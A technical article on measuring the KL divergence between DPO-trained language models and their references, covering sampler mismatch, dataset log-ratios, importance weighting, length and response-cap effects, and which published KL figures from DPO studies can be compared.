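Comparing the engine's log-probabilities for its own tokens with those from the scoring code, using the same weights, tests the sampler. If the engine returns the probabilities it actually sampled from, the average difference estimates KL(s‖π_ref), where s is now the reference as the engine runs it. For the toy reference at T = 0.5, this KL is 8.1 nats per response instead of zero. With correct settings, only the engine mismatch remains. Li and colleagues use the same comparison to separate engine error from the effect of outdated weights, and the framework described in Swift's *training inference mismatch* can log such differences without altering training.

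If the engine returns only the original, untempered log-probabilities, this comparison will miss a wrong temperature too. Another check uses the full next-token distributions. When tokens are sampled from a model at temperature 1, the average of −log π(y_t|h_t) equals the average of the model's entropy, −Σ_v π(v|h_t) · log π(v|h_t), at the same positions. In the toy model at T = 0.5, the −log π of the policy's sampled tokens is 3.7 nats per response below its entropy, again a gap of more than 40 standard errors with 512 responses.

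## What is measured when the responses come from the preference dataset?

DPO training already computes log-ratios for the responses in the preference dataset, so these are available without generating new responses. Training code commonly logs the average log-ratios of the preferred and rejected responses, multiplied by β, as "rewards". Dividing a logged reward by β recovers the average log-ratio. With β = 0.1, a reward of −0.69 on preferred responses means an average log-ratio of −6.9 nats.

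This works only if the reward is β times a summed log-ratio. In the related method from *SimPO* (2024), the reward is β times the policy's average log-probability per token. It doesn't include the reference, so rescaling can't turn it into a log-ratio.

### The dataset as a sampler

The identity derived earlier for other samplers applies to dataset responses too. If d is their distribution, then

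E_d[log-ratio] = KL(d‖π_ref) − KL(d‖π).

The average log-ratio therefore measures how much better the policy predicts the dataset responses than the reference does. It can have either sign and almost any size. The table shows the average for the toy model on datasets with different shares of Bs. Every row uses the same policy and the same reference, so their sequence-level KL is always 10.5 nats.

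| Share of Bs in the dataset | Average log-ratio (nats) |
|---|---|
| 20%, like the reference | −9.2 |
| 25% | −4.2 |
| 30% | 0.7 |
| 40%, like the policy | 10.5 |
| 50% | 20.3 |

Only a dataset that resembles the policy's own output gives the right answer, and a preference dataset collected before training has no reason to.

Logs from training batches have a further problem because training has adjusted the log-ratios of those same responses. After several passes through the data, a policy may have memorized some preferred responses without becoming more likely to write similar ones. Held-out responses avoid this, but their average log-ratio is still taken over the dataset's distribution rather than the policy's.

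### When the average is minus the forward KL

If the dataset responses follow the reference's distribution, the average log-ratio is the negative of the forward KL, as in the earlier case of a server that sampled from the reference. This average starts at zero and falls as the policy moves away from the reference.

Rafailov and colleagues use this to explain why the rewards of preferred and rejected responses often fall together during training. They argue that the reference model has usually had supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses, so its distribution should be close to the distribution of those responses. The average log-ratio of preferred responses is then approximately minus the forward KL, and it should fall as the trained model moves away from the reference.

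Rafailov and colleagues also plotted win rates on their summarization task against the square root of this approximate forward KL, measured on held-out preferred responses. Win rates rose and then fell, as they had in the plots against reverse KL. They concluded that a falling likelihood of preferred responses is not necessarily a problem, and that some decline even goes with improvement.

The approximation fails when the reference doesn't match the preferred responses, for example because another model wrote them and the reference was never fine-tuned on them. A negative average doesn't prove that they match. In the second row of the table, the average is −4.2, but the forward KL is 9.2.

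The judge's selection can also break the match, even if the reference wrote every response. Suppose the toy reference writes two responses to each prompt and the judge prefers the one with more Bs. Preferred responses then average about 22.3 Bs and rejected ones 17.7, which gives average log-ratios of −6.9 and −11.4 nats. The mean of these two values, −9.2, equals minus the forward KL, but neither value does on its own. Pooling the two groups undoes the selection because it restores the full set of responses the reference wrote. But the selection effects may not cancel if the dataset keeps only the best and worst of several responses.

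A derivation by Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization*, suggests a way to test the match. They define the sequential KL of a response as the sum of exact next-token KLs along it. With the reference first, this is

SeqKL(x,y) = Σ_t KL(π_ref(·|h_t) ‖ π(·|h_t)).

If the tokens of y come from the reference, the average log-ratio at each position is the negative of the exact KL at that position. The log-ratio of a response plus its sequential KL should therefore average to zero. In the toy example, this sum averages +2.2 nats for preferred responses, −2.2 nats for rejected ones, and zero for the two groups together. On real data, an average many standard errors from zero would rule out the forward-KL interpretation, while an average near zero would support it without proving it, since errors at different positions can cancel.

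Even a perfect estimate of the forward KL can miss the most important difference between the trained model and its reference. In the earlier three-response example, the forward KL is about 0.1 nats, but the reverse KL is 4.3 nats because of a response that the dataset doesn't contain.

### Exact KLs along dataset responses

Zeng and colleagues use the sequential KL both in a training loss and as a measurement. They trained GPT-2 Large on film reviews with DPO at β = 0.1 and found that the sequential KL grew considerably faster on rejected responses than on preferred ones. They took this as evidence that DPO controls the divergence poorly on rejected responses. Their method, TDPO, adds a term to the loss to limit it.

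A sequential KL resembles the Rao-Blackwell estimate, except that its prefixes come from the dataset. Reverse KL weights each prefix by the policy's probability of reaching it. If DPO has made a model unlikely to produce the kind of text found in rejected responses, its next-token distributions along that text could change enormously while adding almost nothing to the reverse KL. The sequential KL can therefore grow faster on rejected responses even if the policy's own output has barely changed.

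The direction of the plotted KL is also uncertain. The captions and the published code for the loss put the reference first, which makes it a forward KL at each position. But an appendix repeats the plots under the label "forward KL", which suggests that the main plots may show the reverse direction. A sum of reverse next-token KLs over dataset prefixes generally equals neither the forward nor the reverse sequence-level KL.

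### The KL curves for SimPO and AlphaDPO

*SimPO* plots a "KL divergence" between the policy and the reference on held-out preferred responses, for DPO and SimPO at several values of β. Increasing β reduced it for both methods, more sharply for DPO. The paper calls SimPO's divergence reasonably small, even though the SimPO loss contains no penalty for moving away from the reference.

The plot's caption and discussion identify the responses but give no formula. The curve could show an average log-ratio, possibly with its sign reversed, or a sum of exact next-token KLs, but neither would be the reverse KL. Interpreting it as the forward KL is also doubtful, because this experiment used a Mistral model whose supervised fine-tuning was on UltraChat rather than the preference dataset. The curves show that β affects the policy's behavior on preferred responses, but they can't establish that the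 text SimPO models generate stays close to the reference.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaDPO*, add to SimPO's loss a margin that depends on the log-ratios of each pair. A coefficient α sets its strength, and α = 0 gives SimPO. They plot "KL divergence" separately for preferred and rejected responses and report that, as α increases, it stays stable or falls slightly compared with SimPO.

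These plots also come without a formula. Wu and colleagues say that they followed TDPO's design principles, which points to a sequential KL. Yet their theoretical argument treats the sequential KL of a response as interchangeable with a single log-ratio. In the main text, they approximate it by

log π_ref(y|x) − log π(y|x),

which is minus the log-ratio. The proof in their appendix uses the log-ratio with the opposite sign, and then swaps the preferred and rejected responses in the last step to reach the same result.

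The version in the main text is correct on average for responses sampled from the reference, but Wu and colleagues apply it to the difference between a preferred and a rejected response, where the judge's selection matters most. In the toy example, the sequential KL is 9.2 nats for every response, so the true difference is zero, but the log-ratios differ by 4.4 nats on average. This discrepancy undermines the claimed equivalence with TDPO but not the benchmark results, which don't depend on that equivalence.

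Without the formula, the comparison with SimPO is also ambiguous. If the curves show sequential KLs, a lower curve means the next-token distributions changed less along those responses. If they show minus the log-ratio, a lower curve on preferred responses means only that the policy gives those responses more probability.

### Single log-ratios and KTO's reference point

Some papers use "KL divergence" for the log-ratio of a single response. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes the DPO loss as comparing a "chosen KL divergence" with a "rejected KL divergence", each defined as log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x). Its "down-sampled" version sums the log-ratios of the same number of randomly selected tokens from each response, so that the longer one doesn't dominate the loss. The method uses only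 these sums, so the name doesn't affect how it works. But the KL divergence itself is the average of the full log-ratio over the policy's responses, and one response's log-ratio is a single term in that average.

The next table applies the different definitions to the toy example in which the reference writes both responses and the judge prefers more Bs.

| Quantity | Preferred (nats) | Rejected (nats) |
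|---|---|---|
| Average log-ratio, the "KL" of Lu and colleagues | −6.9 | −11.4 |
| Minus the average log-ratio, as in Rafailov and colleagues | 6.9 | 11.4 |
| Sequential KL, reference first | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| Sequential KL, policy first | 10.5 | 10.5 |

The last row matches the reverse KL only because the toy model has the same next-token KL after every prefix.

KTO (Ethayarajh et al., 2024) trains on individual responses labeled good or bad, and compares each response's implicit reward with a reference point. *SimPO*'s summary of preference losses defines this point as β times KL(π‖π_ref), averaged over the dataset, so dividing it by β gives the reverse KL.

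Estimating the policy's KL divergence from the reference would require responses sampled from the policy, which KTO training doesn't generate. Instead, KTO pairs each prompt in a batch with a response written for a different prompt, averages the log-ratios, and replaces a negative average with zero. The result therefore reflects how training changed the probability of irrelevant answers from the dataset. This may be good enough for a baseline in the loss, but a "KL" logged from it does not estimate the policy's distance from the reference, and a logged zero may come from a negative average.

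### Can importance weights repair the estimate?

Importance sampling corrects for the wrong sampler by giving more weight to responses that the policy would produce more often. For responses from the reference, the weight is w = π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), and

KL(π‖π_ref) = E_{π_ref}[w · log-ratio].

Multiplying by w turns an average over the reference's responses into an average over the policy's, so the formula is exact. For dataset responses in general, the denominator of w must be d(y|x), the probability that the dataset's source would produce that response. Nobody knows this probability for text written by people, and it is often unavailable for text from a commercial model.

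Even when the reference wrote the responses, the weights vary too much. In the toy model, an A has weight 0.75 and a B has weight 2, so the average squared weight for one token is

0.8 × 0.75² + 0.2 × 2² = 1.25.

A response's weight is the product of its per-token weights, so if the average squared weight is 1.25 per token, it is 1.25^100, or about 5 billion, for a 100-token response. The average weight is one, but estimating it with a standard error of 10% would take about 500 billion responses.

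The two models rarely write the same kind of response. More than half of the policy's responses have at least 40 Bs, but the reference writes such a response only about four times in a million. In about two thirds of samples of 512 reference responses, no response has more than 33 Bs. In those samples, the weighted estimate averages about 0.2 nats instead of 10.5.

A common variant divides by the sum of the weights, which makes the estimate a weighted average of the log-ratios in the sample. The estimate therefore can't exceed the largest log-ratio, 3.6 nats for a response with 33 Bs. The average weight does show that something is wrong, since it should be one and is only about 0.09 in these samples.

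Variance exaggerates the difficulty somewhat, because it depends on responses so rare that they hardly affect a typical estimate. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2018), in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*, show that the number of samples needed grows roughly as the exponential of the KL from the target distribution to the sampler, which here is the KL we want to estimate. For the toy model, the rough threshold is about 35,000 responses, and a reliable estimate would take many more because the log-weights vary so widely. A KL of 20 nats would put the threshold near 500 million.

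Weighting is practical when the KL is well below one or two nats, as it may be early in a DPO run. Above that, sampling new responses takes far less compute. Twenty-one responses sampled from the toy policy itself are enough for a standard error of 10%.

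## How does the divergence grow with response length?

Sequence-level KL is a sum over token positions, so longer responses usually have a larger divergence. The growth is linear only if every position contributes equally. In real models the contributions vary along the response, and DPO often changes response length.

### The sum over positions

Grouping the terms of the chain rule by position gives

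KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ_t S_t · D_t.

S_t is the probability that a response from the policy reaches position t, and D_t is the average next-token KL at position t over the responses that reach it. A response adds nothing to the sequence-level KL after it ends.

The values of S_t add up to the mean response length, including the end-of-sequence token. If D_t is the same at every position, the KL is that value times the mean length, even when lengths vary. The toy model has a next-token KL of 0.1047 nats everywhere, so the KL is 5.0 nats for 48-token responses, 26.8 nats for 256 tokens and 105 nats for 1,000 tokens.

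Now suppose that D_t is 0.5 nats at the first 20 positions and 0.02 nats after that.

| Response length (tokens) | Toy model (nats) | High early KL (nats) | High early KL, per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 5.0 | 10.6 | 0.22 |
| 256 | 26.8 | 14.7 | 0.06 |
| 1,000 | 105 | 29.6 | 0.03 |

In this second case, a response 21 times as long has only 2.8 times the KL. Dividing by length doesn't remove the effect of length, since the KL per token falls from 0.22 to 0.03 while both models stay the same.

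Bounds based on the KL also become weaker as responses get longer. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) proves that the average similarity between two independent responses from the same model, scored from 0 to 1, can differ between two models by at most the square root of their KL. This difference can never exceed 1 anyway, so the bound is uninformative once the KL reaches one nat, which happens at the tenth token in the toy model.

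Lu and colleagues show that a log-ratio is a sum over tokens, so a longer response has more terms. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites them for the claim that longer sequences accumulate disproportionately more KL, which their derivation does not establish. For the KL to grow faster than the length, D_t would have to rise along the response, but it falls in the one profile of a DPO model described below.

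### Measured profiles

In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) used 1,000 instructions to compare a Llama 3 chat model trained with several rounds of DPO to the supervised model it started from. At each position they drew 1,000 tokens from the DPO model and averaged the log-ratios. The next-token KL was high for the first tokens and much lower later.

In a second experiment, Qi and colleagues generated the first t tokens with the DPO model and the rest with the reference. The sequence-level KL of this mixed sampler from the reference equals the sum of the first t per-position terms, because the two samplers use the same next-token distributions after that. For a given KL, the mixed responses scored higher on a reward model than responses from a baseline that blended the two models at every token. They conclude that what DPO learned is concentrated in the early tokens.

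This suggests that the early positions yield more reward per nat, but they don't necessarily account for most of the KL. In the table's second example, D_t drops by a factor of 25 after position 20, yet two thirds of the KL of a 1,000-token response comes from later positions. A profile can also fall because only long responses reach the late positions, and the prompts that produce them may be ones on which the two models differ less.

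The changes are also uneven across the vocabulary. In *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with DPO and averaged each vocabulary token's log-ratio over the responses in a validation set. A small share of tokens had very different probabilities under the two models, and this share grew as β fell. These averages come from dataset responses, so they show which tokens DPO affected but not how much each contributes to the reverse KL.

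More detailed evidence comes from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, compares Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained this way, one with the DAPO recipe and one with SimpleRL, on responses the trained models wrote to competition mathematics problems. More than 83% of token positions showed almost no change with DAPO, and more than 98% with SimpleRL. The average change was largest near the start of a response, fell through the middle and rose modestly at the end, though individual responses had large changes scattered throughout.

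Those figures use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is symmetric and can't exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats. In the main analysis, the team applied it after top-p truncation. The figures can't be added up to give a sequence-level KL, since a position with a KL of 20 nats would still count for at most 0.69. It is also unclear whether DPO changes are equally sparse. The same team found that supervised fine-tuning changed many more positions and raised the divergence along the whole response. Like supervised fine-tuning, DPO learns from stored text, but it uses a different loss.

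The sequence-level KL can grow linearly with length even if training changes the next-token distribution at only a few positions. If the next-token KL is 1 nat at one position in 50 and zero elsewhere, and this rate stays constant through the response, the sequence-level KL grows by an average of 0.02 nats per token. Sparsity mainly makes the total vary more between responses, because some contain more of these positions than others.

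### Response caps and missing end tokens

Generation usually stops at a maximum number of tokens, the response cap. With a cap of M tokens, a response that hasn't ended by then is cut off, and its log-ratio covers only the first M tokens. The average log-ratio then estimates

KL_M = Σ_{t≤M} S_t · D_t,

which is the true KL divergence between the two models' distributions over capped responses. No term is negative, so raising the cap can only increase KL_M or leave it unchanged. An estimate of it with k1 may still fall as the cap rises, because the extra tokens can have negative log-ratios. Estimates from per-token k3 or exact next-token sums can't fall if the responses are the same.

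The cap hardly matters if nearly all responses end well before it, but it matters a great deal if DPO has made the policy less likely to stop. For example, the toy reference could have a 1% chance of ending at each position, for a mean length of 100 tokens. One policy has the same chance of ending, while another has only a 0.1% chance, for a mean length of 1,000. When they don't end, both policies choose between A and B as before.

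| Response cap (tokens) | KL, policy that ends like the reference (nats) | KL, policy that rarely ends (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 7.5 | 13.4 |
| 256 | 9.6 | 25.1 |
| 512 | 10.3 | 44.6 |
| 1,024 | 10.4 | 71.3 |
| 2,048 | 10.4 | 96.9 |
| None | 10.4 | 111.3 |

For the first policy, any length cap of 512 or more gives nearly the full KL. For the second, the measured KL depends mostly on the cap. Nearly all of the increase at higher caps comes from the extra text, in which A and B keep adding 0.1 nats per token. The lower probability of the end-of-sequence token directly adds only about 0.007 nats per position.

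Liu and colleagues found that, among tokens that appeared at least 100 times, DPO lowered the probability of the end-of-sequence token the most, and lowered it further at smaller β. At β = 0.01, the setting with the best benchmark score, the average response grew from 205 to 359 tokens.

The share of responses that reach the cap shows how much text is missing. At a cap of 512, this share is 0.6% for the first toy policy and 60% for the second. With saved per-token values, one can compute the KL at every smaller cap from the same responses. A plot of KL against cap that flattens before the largest cap suggests that little is missing, but if it is still rising there, the cap should be reported as part of the result.

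Some scripts append an end-of-sequence token to every response before scoring it, including responses cut off at the length limit. If the policy gives that token one twentieth of the reference's probability at the cut, this subtracts about 3 nats from the log-ratio for a token the policy never produced. Discarding unfinished responses is no better, since it changes the distribution being sampled and removes the longest responses. It also helps to check whether a "maximum length" setting includes the prompt, because if it does, long prompts leave less room for the response.

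### Is a KL between 0 and 10 safe?

Hugging Face's TRL training FAQ recommends keeping the KL between 0 and 10 so that the trained model's text stays close to the reference model's. The advice is for reinforcement learning, and the FAQ gives no derivation of the range. Its example settings limit responses to 32 new tokens.

A KL of 10 nats averages about 0.31 nats per token over 32 tokens, but only 0.01 over a 1,000-token answer, so the two models would have to be far more alike at a typical position in the longer answer. The toy model's KL is 3.3 nats at 32 tokens, well inside the range, and passes 10 nats at the 96th token, although neither model has changed.

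So the range doesn't carry over to long answers. A chat model with a KL of 30 nats over 500 tokens has moved less per token than a summarizer with a KL of 8 nats over 32 tokens. It would also be a mistake to scale the range in proportion to length. Multiplying 0.31 nats per token by 1,000 tokens would allow 310 nats, but nothing in the FAQ suggests that a KL that large is safe for a long answer, and the early tokens could account for far more than their share of it.

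### Which per-token average?

Dividing by length to compare long and short responses gives different results depending on whether you divide before or after averaging. In the earlier example with responses of 10 and 190 tokens, dividing each response's log-ratio by its length and then averaging gave 0.30 nats per token, while dividing the total log-ratio by the total number of tokens gave 0.12.

Dividing the totals weights each response's rate by its length. If T is the length of a response and a is its log-ratio divided by T, the two averages are related by

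total log-ratio / total tokens = mean of a + Cov(T, a) / mean of T.

The two averages agree when a response's KL per token is unrelated to its length. If the next-token KL is high at the start of a response and low afterwards, short responses have a higher KL per token, so its covariance with length is negative and the response-by-response average is larger.

Training code uses both conventions. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, calls them "token-mean" and "sequence-mean-then-token-mean" and advises readers to check which one their trainer uses. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) describes GRPO's loss as averaging within each response first, so a token in a long response counts for less, but TRL's GRPO loss divides by the total number of tokens. A "per-token KL" copied from a training log could therefore be either average.

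Length normalization can also enter the DPO loss itself. *Limite 1B* (2026), a language model technical report, describes a DPO run that replaces each response's summed log-ratio with its mean per token and sets β to 5. This is equivalent to using the sum with β = 0.05 for a 100-token response and β = 0.01 for a 500-token response. This β is therefore not on the same scale as in ordinary DPO, and dividing a logged reward by 5 gives the mean log-ratio per token, not the response's total log-ratio.

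Every per-token figure also depends on the tokenizer. A KL of 10.5 nats over 100 tokens is 0.105 nats per token, but if another tokenizer splits the same text into 130 tokens, the same total is 0.081 nats per token. Similarly, a response cap of 256 tokens allows different amounts of text for different models. Nats per character or per byte are easier to compare across model families, although these averages still depend on response length.

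In some DPO runs, the policy and the reference don't share a tokenizer. For example, Liu and colleagues trained a Llama 2 model with a Llama 3 model as the reference. Without a common vocabulary, one can't compute the next-token KL at each position and can only compare the probabilities that the two models give to whole responses.

### Length and KL across DPO runs

In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) found only a weak correlation between response length and KL across training runs, although runs with longer responses might be expected to have higher KL if the KL adds up token by token. They trained 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia models on a summarization dataset and a dialogue dataset, using β values of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5. Some runs included a penalty that made DPO favor shorter responses. They measured length and KL on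 256 held-out prompts, at temperature 1 with a maximum length of 512 tokens.

Without the length penalty, a smaller β gave longer responses. With it, runs at small β produced responses of about the same average length as runs at β = 0.5, but their KL was significantly higher. Park and colleagues concluded that length only partly explains the KL.

The sequence-level KL is a sum over positions, but length alone doesn't predict which run has the highest KL. A run's KL equals its mean response length multiplied by its average KL per token, with every token weighted equally. Two runs that average 80 tokens per response, at 0.05 and 0.15 nats per token, have KLs of 4 and 12 nats. A third that averages 160 tokens at 0.05 nats per token has a KL of 8 nats. In the experiments, lowering β raised both the length and the KL per token, and the length penalty then brought the length back down without undoing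 the increase in KL per token.

Length can still account for much of the gap in KL between two runs. On the dialogue task at β = 0.1, Park and colleagues compared runs with and without the penalty after two passes through the data. The penalized run had less than 40% of the other's KL, and its responses were roughly half as long. Its KL per token was therefore at most about 80% as high, so the shorter responses accounted for most of the difference in KL.

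### Length and log-ratio within one run

The link is stronger within a single run. Park and colleagues regressed the implicit reward on length for the policy's own responses and found that length explained 30% to 46% of the variance. The implicit reward is β times the log-ratio, so length explains the same share of the variance in the log-ratio. The correlation was weak or absent for the preferred and rejected responses in the dataset. They interpret this as a bias toward length that appears outside the training data.

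Summing the log-ratios of individual tokens would produce a similar pattern by itself. Suppose the toy model's response lengths had a mean of 100 tokens and a standard deviation of 30, independent of the text. Length would then explain 30% of the variance in the log-ratios of the policy's responses, because each extra token adds 0.1 nats on average. In a dataset with about 29% Bs, the average token has a log-ratio of zero, so length would explain nothing. An R² of 30% to 46% is therefore weak evidence that the policy has learned to favor length as such. The much longer responses are better evidence.

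Rafailov and colleagues ran a similar regression for each model size and checkpoint in their summarization experiments:

log-ratio of y = γ · (length of y) + error.

They again used the model's own responses to held-out prompts. R² was higher for the 1-billion-parameter model than for the larger ones, and higher in runs with a larger β, which stay closer to the reference. They suggest that a model relies more on simple features such as length when it has little capacity or is held close to the reference.

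The regression has no intercept, which affects how to read both of its outputs. The fitted γ is a third kind of per-token average, which weights each response's rate by the square of the response's length. For the responses of 10 and 190 tokens, γ is 0.101, compared with 0.12 and 0.30 for the other two averages. Multiplying γ by the mean length therefore doesn't generally give the KL.

R² is also ambiguous when a regression has no intercept, because some statistics packages then measure variation around zero instead of around the mean. By that definition, the original toy model would have an R² of 83%, even though all its responses have the same length, so length can't explain any of the differences between them.

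This second kind of R² tends to rise with the KL, because log-ratios become large compared with their scatter. If Rafailov and colleagues used it, that could help explain the high values for the smallest model, which had the highest KL at a given β, but not the higher values at larger β, where the KL was lower.

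## Which published KL figures from DPO runs can be compared?

Very few published KL figures from DPO runs can be compared numerically. A KL estimate depends on both models, the prompts, the sampler, the response cap and how length is handled, and most DPO papers don't state all of these. Several report the KL only as points on a plot. Comparing runs within one study is usually safer, because the unstated choices are probably the same for every run.

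### What the studies measured

The tables below cover DPO runs from six studies. Park et al. and Rafailov et al. trained Pythia models, while Amini et al. and Re et al. measured the KL of a GPT-2 film-review model. *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO* (Ahrabian, Lin et al., 2024) compares DPO on Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium with SimPO and LN-DPO, which divides each log-ratio in the DPO loss by the response's length. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (Lee, Han et al., 2025) introduces ε-DPO, which raises or lowers β separately for each preference pair during training.

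"HH" in the table is Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogue dataset, and a supervised model is one fine-tuned on example responses before DPO.

| Study | Policy | Reference | Prompts used for the KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | Pythia 2.8B, β of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5 | Supervised model for summaries, unclear for dialogue | 256 held-out prompts |
| Rafailov and colleagues | Pythia 1B, 2.8B and 6.9B, seven unlisted values of β | Supervised model of the same size | 256 held-out Reddit posts |
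| Ahrabian and colleagues | Phi-3 Medium, β from 0.01 to 0.5 | Supervised model | HH test set, number not stated |
| Lee and colleagues | Gemma-2 2B, β from 0.01 to 0.5 | Supervised model trained on preferred responses | HH test set, number not stated |
| Amini and colleagues | GPT-2 film-review model | Same model before DPO | Openings of 512 film reviews |
| Re and colleagues, GPT-2 | Same recipe, retrained, β of 0.1 | Same model before DPO | Openings of 512 film reviews |
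| Re and colleagues, Tülu-3 | Published 8B DPO model | Published supervised model | 512 AlpacaEval 2 instructions |

The next table shows how each study took its measurement.

| Study | Direction | Sampling | Cap (tokens) | Total or per token | Estimator | Responses | Published KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | Reverse | Temperature 1 | 512 | Not stated | Not stated | 256 | Plot only |
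| Rafailov and colleagues | Reverse | Temperature 1 | 512 | Total, judging by the notation | Not stated | At least 256 | Plot only, partly as √KL |
| Ahrabian and colleagues | Reverse, judging by the samples | Temperature 0.7, top-p 0.95 | 256 | Total | Log-probability difference | Not stated | 55.0 for the best DPO run |
| Lee and colleagues | Not stated | Temperature 1 | 1,024 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Plot only |
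| Amini and colleagues | Reverse | Consistent with the scored policy | 50 | Total | k1, Rao-Blackwell and others | 4,000 per prompt | 6.76 nats |
| Re and colleagues, GPT-2 | Reverse | Temperature 1, no top-k or top-p | 50 and 256 | Total | k1, Rao-Blackwell and others | 4,000 per prompt | 6.69 nats at 50 tokens |
| Re and colleagues, Tülu-3 | Reverse | Temperature 1, no top-k or top-p | 256 | Total | k1 and Rao-Blackwell | 100 per prompt | Plot only |

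The two Pythia studies give a temperature but don't mention top-k or top-p. Both ran the original DPO code, so they probably computed the KL in the same way, but neither describes the calculation. Re and colleagues give the most complete account, including the 32-bit precision of the sampling, but for the chat models they plot the KL without giving its value.

With these gaps in mind, the published figures can be sorted by what they can support.

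| Figures | Comparable | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 at 50 tokens, from Amini and colleagues and Re and colleagues | As numbers | Same recipe, direction, cap and unit |
| Pythia, from Park and colleagues and Rafailov and colleagues | As an ordering within each study | Plots only, and the settings can't be matched point by point |
| IMDb runs in the original DPO paper | As an ordering within the study | The KL changes with β and the training step |
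| Gemma-2, from Lee and colleagues | As an ordering within the study | Direction and estimator not stated |
| Phi-3, from Ahrabian and colleagues | As an ordering, with caution | Sampling below temperature 1 and with top-p |
| Per-token values from Kruzhilov | As an ordering within the study | No conversion to a total without the mean length |
| "Forward KL" plots of Rafailov and colleagues and Lee and colleagues, and the curves in *SimPO* and *AlphaDPO* | Not as the policy's reverse KL | Dataset responses, the other direction, or no stated formula |

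### Do the same task and model family suffice?

The two GPT-2 figures, 6.76 and 6.69 nats, differ by only 1%, although they come from different policies. Re and colleagues trained their own policy following the published recipe, with β = 0.1 and a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶. The agreement suggests that the recipe gives a reproducible KL.

The remaining gap of 0.07 nats is too large to come from random variation in the sampled responses. Each figure averages about two million responses, so its standard error for a fixed set of prompts is roughly 0.0025 nats. But the two studies may have used different prompts. If the true KL varied across prompts with a standard deviation of 1 nat, the average KLs for two independent sets of 512 prompts would typically differ by about 0.06 nats. Retraining the policy could also have changed the KL slightly.

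In both studies, k1 and the Rao-Blackwell estimator have the same mean to two decimal places. This is good evidence that the responses came from the same distribution as the probabilities used in the estimates, because the two means usually differ when the sampling distribution doesn't match.

Using the same task and model family would not have been enough to produce this agreement. Re and colleagues also measured their GPT-2 policy with a cap of 256 tokens, and that KL can't be lower than the 50-token value but could be much higher. The original DPO experiments on IMDb included repeated KL measurements at several values of β, so even one study of this task contains many different KLs. A figure of 6.7 nats is specific to the recipe, stopping point and cap used to obtain it.

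Rafailov and colleagues repeated part of their work with Gemma-2 2B on HH dialogues, the same base model and dataset that Lee and colleagues later used. But the main experiments of Rafailov and colleagues used the RMSProp optimizer with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ and a cap of 512 tokens, while Lee and colleagues used AdamW with a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and a cap of 1,024 tokens. If Rafailov and colleagues kept their main settings for Gemma, two runs with β = 0.1 could end at quite different distances from their references, so a gap between the two plots would not show that either measurement was wrong.

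### The Pythia summarizers

The summarization runs of Park and colleagues and Rafailov and colleagues come closest to being comparable across studies. Both groups trained Pythia 2.8B on the same 92,000 preference pairs, after an epoch of supervised training on summaries. They used the same optimizer, learning rate, batch size and sampling settings. Preferred summaries in the dataset average only 38 tokens, so a 512-token cap should leave out little of the KL even if DPO doubles the length.

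At the same β, the two studies should therefore find similar KLs. This is difficult to check from the papers, because Rafailov and colleagues don't list their seven values of β and neither paper prints its KLs. It is also unclear whether both groups used the same supervised checkpoint or the same 256 posts. Even if the KLs matched, the win rates would not be directly comparable, because the groups used different versions of GPT-4 as the judge.

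It is also unclear which reference model Park and colleagues used for their dialogue results. They write in their appendix that all models in the main experiments had supervised training on the summarization dataset before DPO. Taken literally, this would make the reference for the dialogue models a summarizer. Supervised training on dialogue seems more likely, but the KL would differ between the two cases.

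Within their own study, Rafailov and colleagues used the KL to compare three losses: DPO, IPO, which uses a squared loss, and SLiC, which uses a hinge loss. They measured win rate by having GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset. For all three losses, the win rate generally rose with the KL and then fell. At the same β, IPO generally ended with a lower KL, and the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with it showed little or no decline in win rate.

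They fitted the win rates with a curve from earlier work on RLHF,

win rate ≈ d · (a − b log d), where d = √KL(π‖π_ref)

and a and b are fitted constants. This curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1). Its typical error was half that of a quadratic in the KL itself, but a quadratic in d fitted about as well. The data therefore support √KL as a useful horizontal axis more strongly than they support this particular formula.

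Rafailov and colleagues also tested whether length explained the decline in win rate by training the 2.8-billion-parameter model with Park and colleagues' length penalty. The penalty changed the relation between KL and win rate, but the win rate still fell at high KL. At low KL, the penalized model did worse than the ordinary one. These comparisons need only the ordering of runs, so they are still informative even though the exact KLs are unavailable.

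### When sampling settings can reverse an ordering

Ahrabian and colleagues report KLs, but their sampling makes the values hard to interpret. They define the KL as the difference in log-probability between the supervised model and the trained model, summed over the samples. They give the KL and mean length for the best DPO run, and percentage changes for the best run of each of the other methods. The table converts these percentages to absolute values and adds the KL divided by the mean length.

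| Method | Mean length (tokens) | Reported KL | KL divided by mean length |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 119.8 | 55.0 | 0.46 |
| LN-DPO | 100.8 | 40.7 | 0.40 |
| SimPO | 92.4 | 43.6 | 0.47 |

SimPO's KL is 21% below DPO's, but its responses are 23% shorter, so its KL per token is slightly higher. The lower total therefore doesn't show that SimPO changed the model less at a typical position. LN-DPO has a lower KL by both measures.

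Phi-3's 55.0 is about eight times the GPT-2 policy's 6.7 nats, but this doesn't mean that Phi-3 moved eight times as far from its reference. The Phi-3 responses were much longer, with a cap of 256 tokens instead of 50, and the sampling settings differed. Ahrabian and colleagues also don't say whether they computed the log-probabilities at temperature 0.7 or 1.

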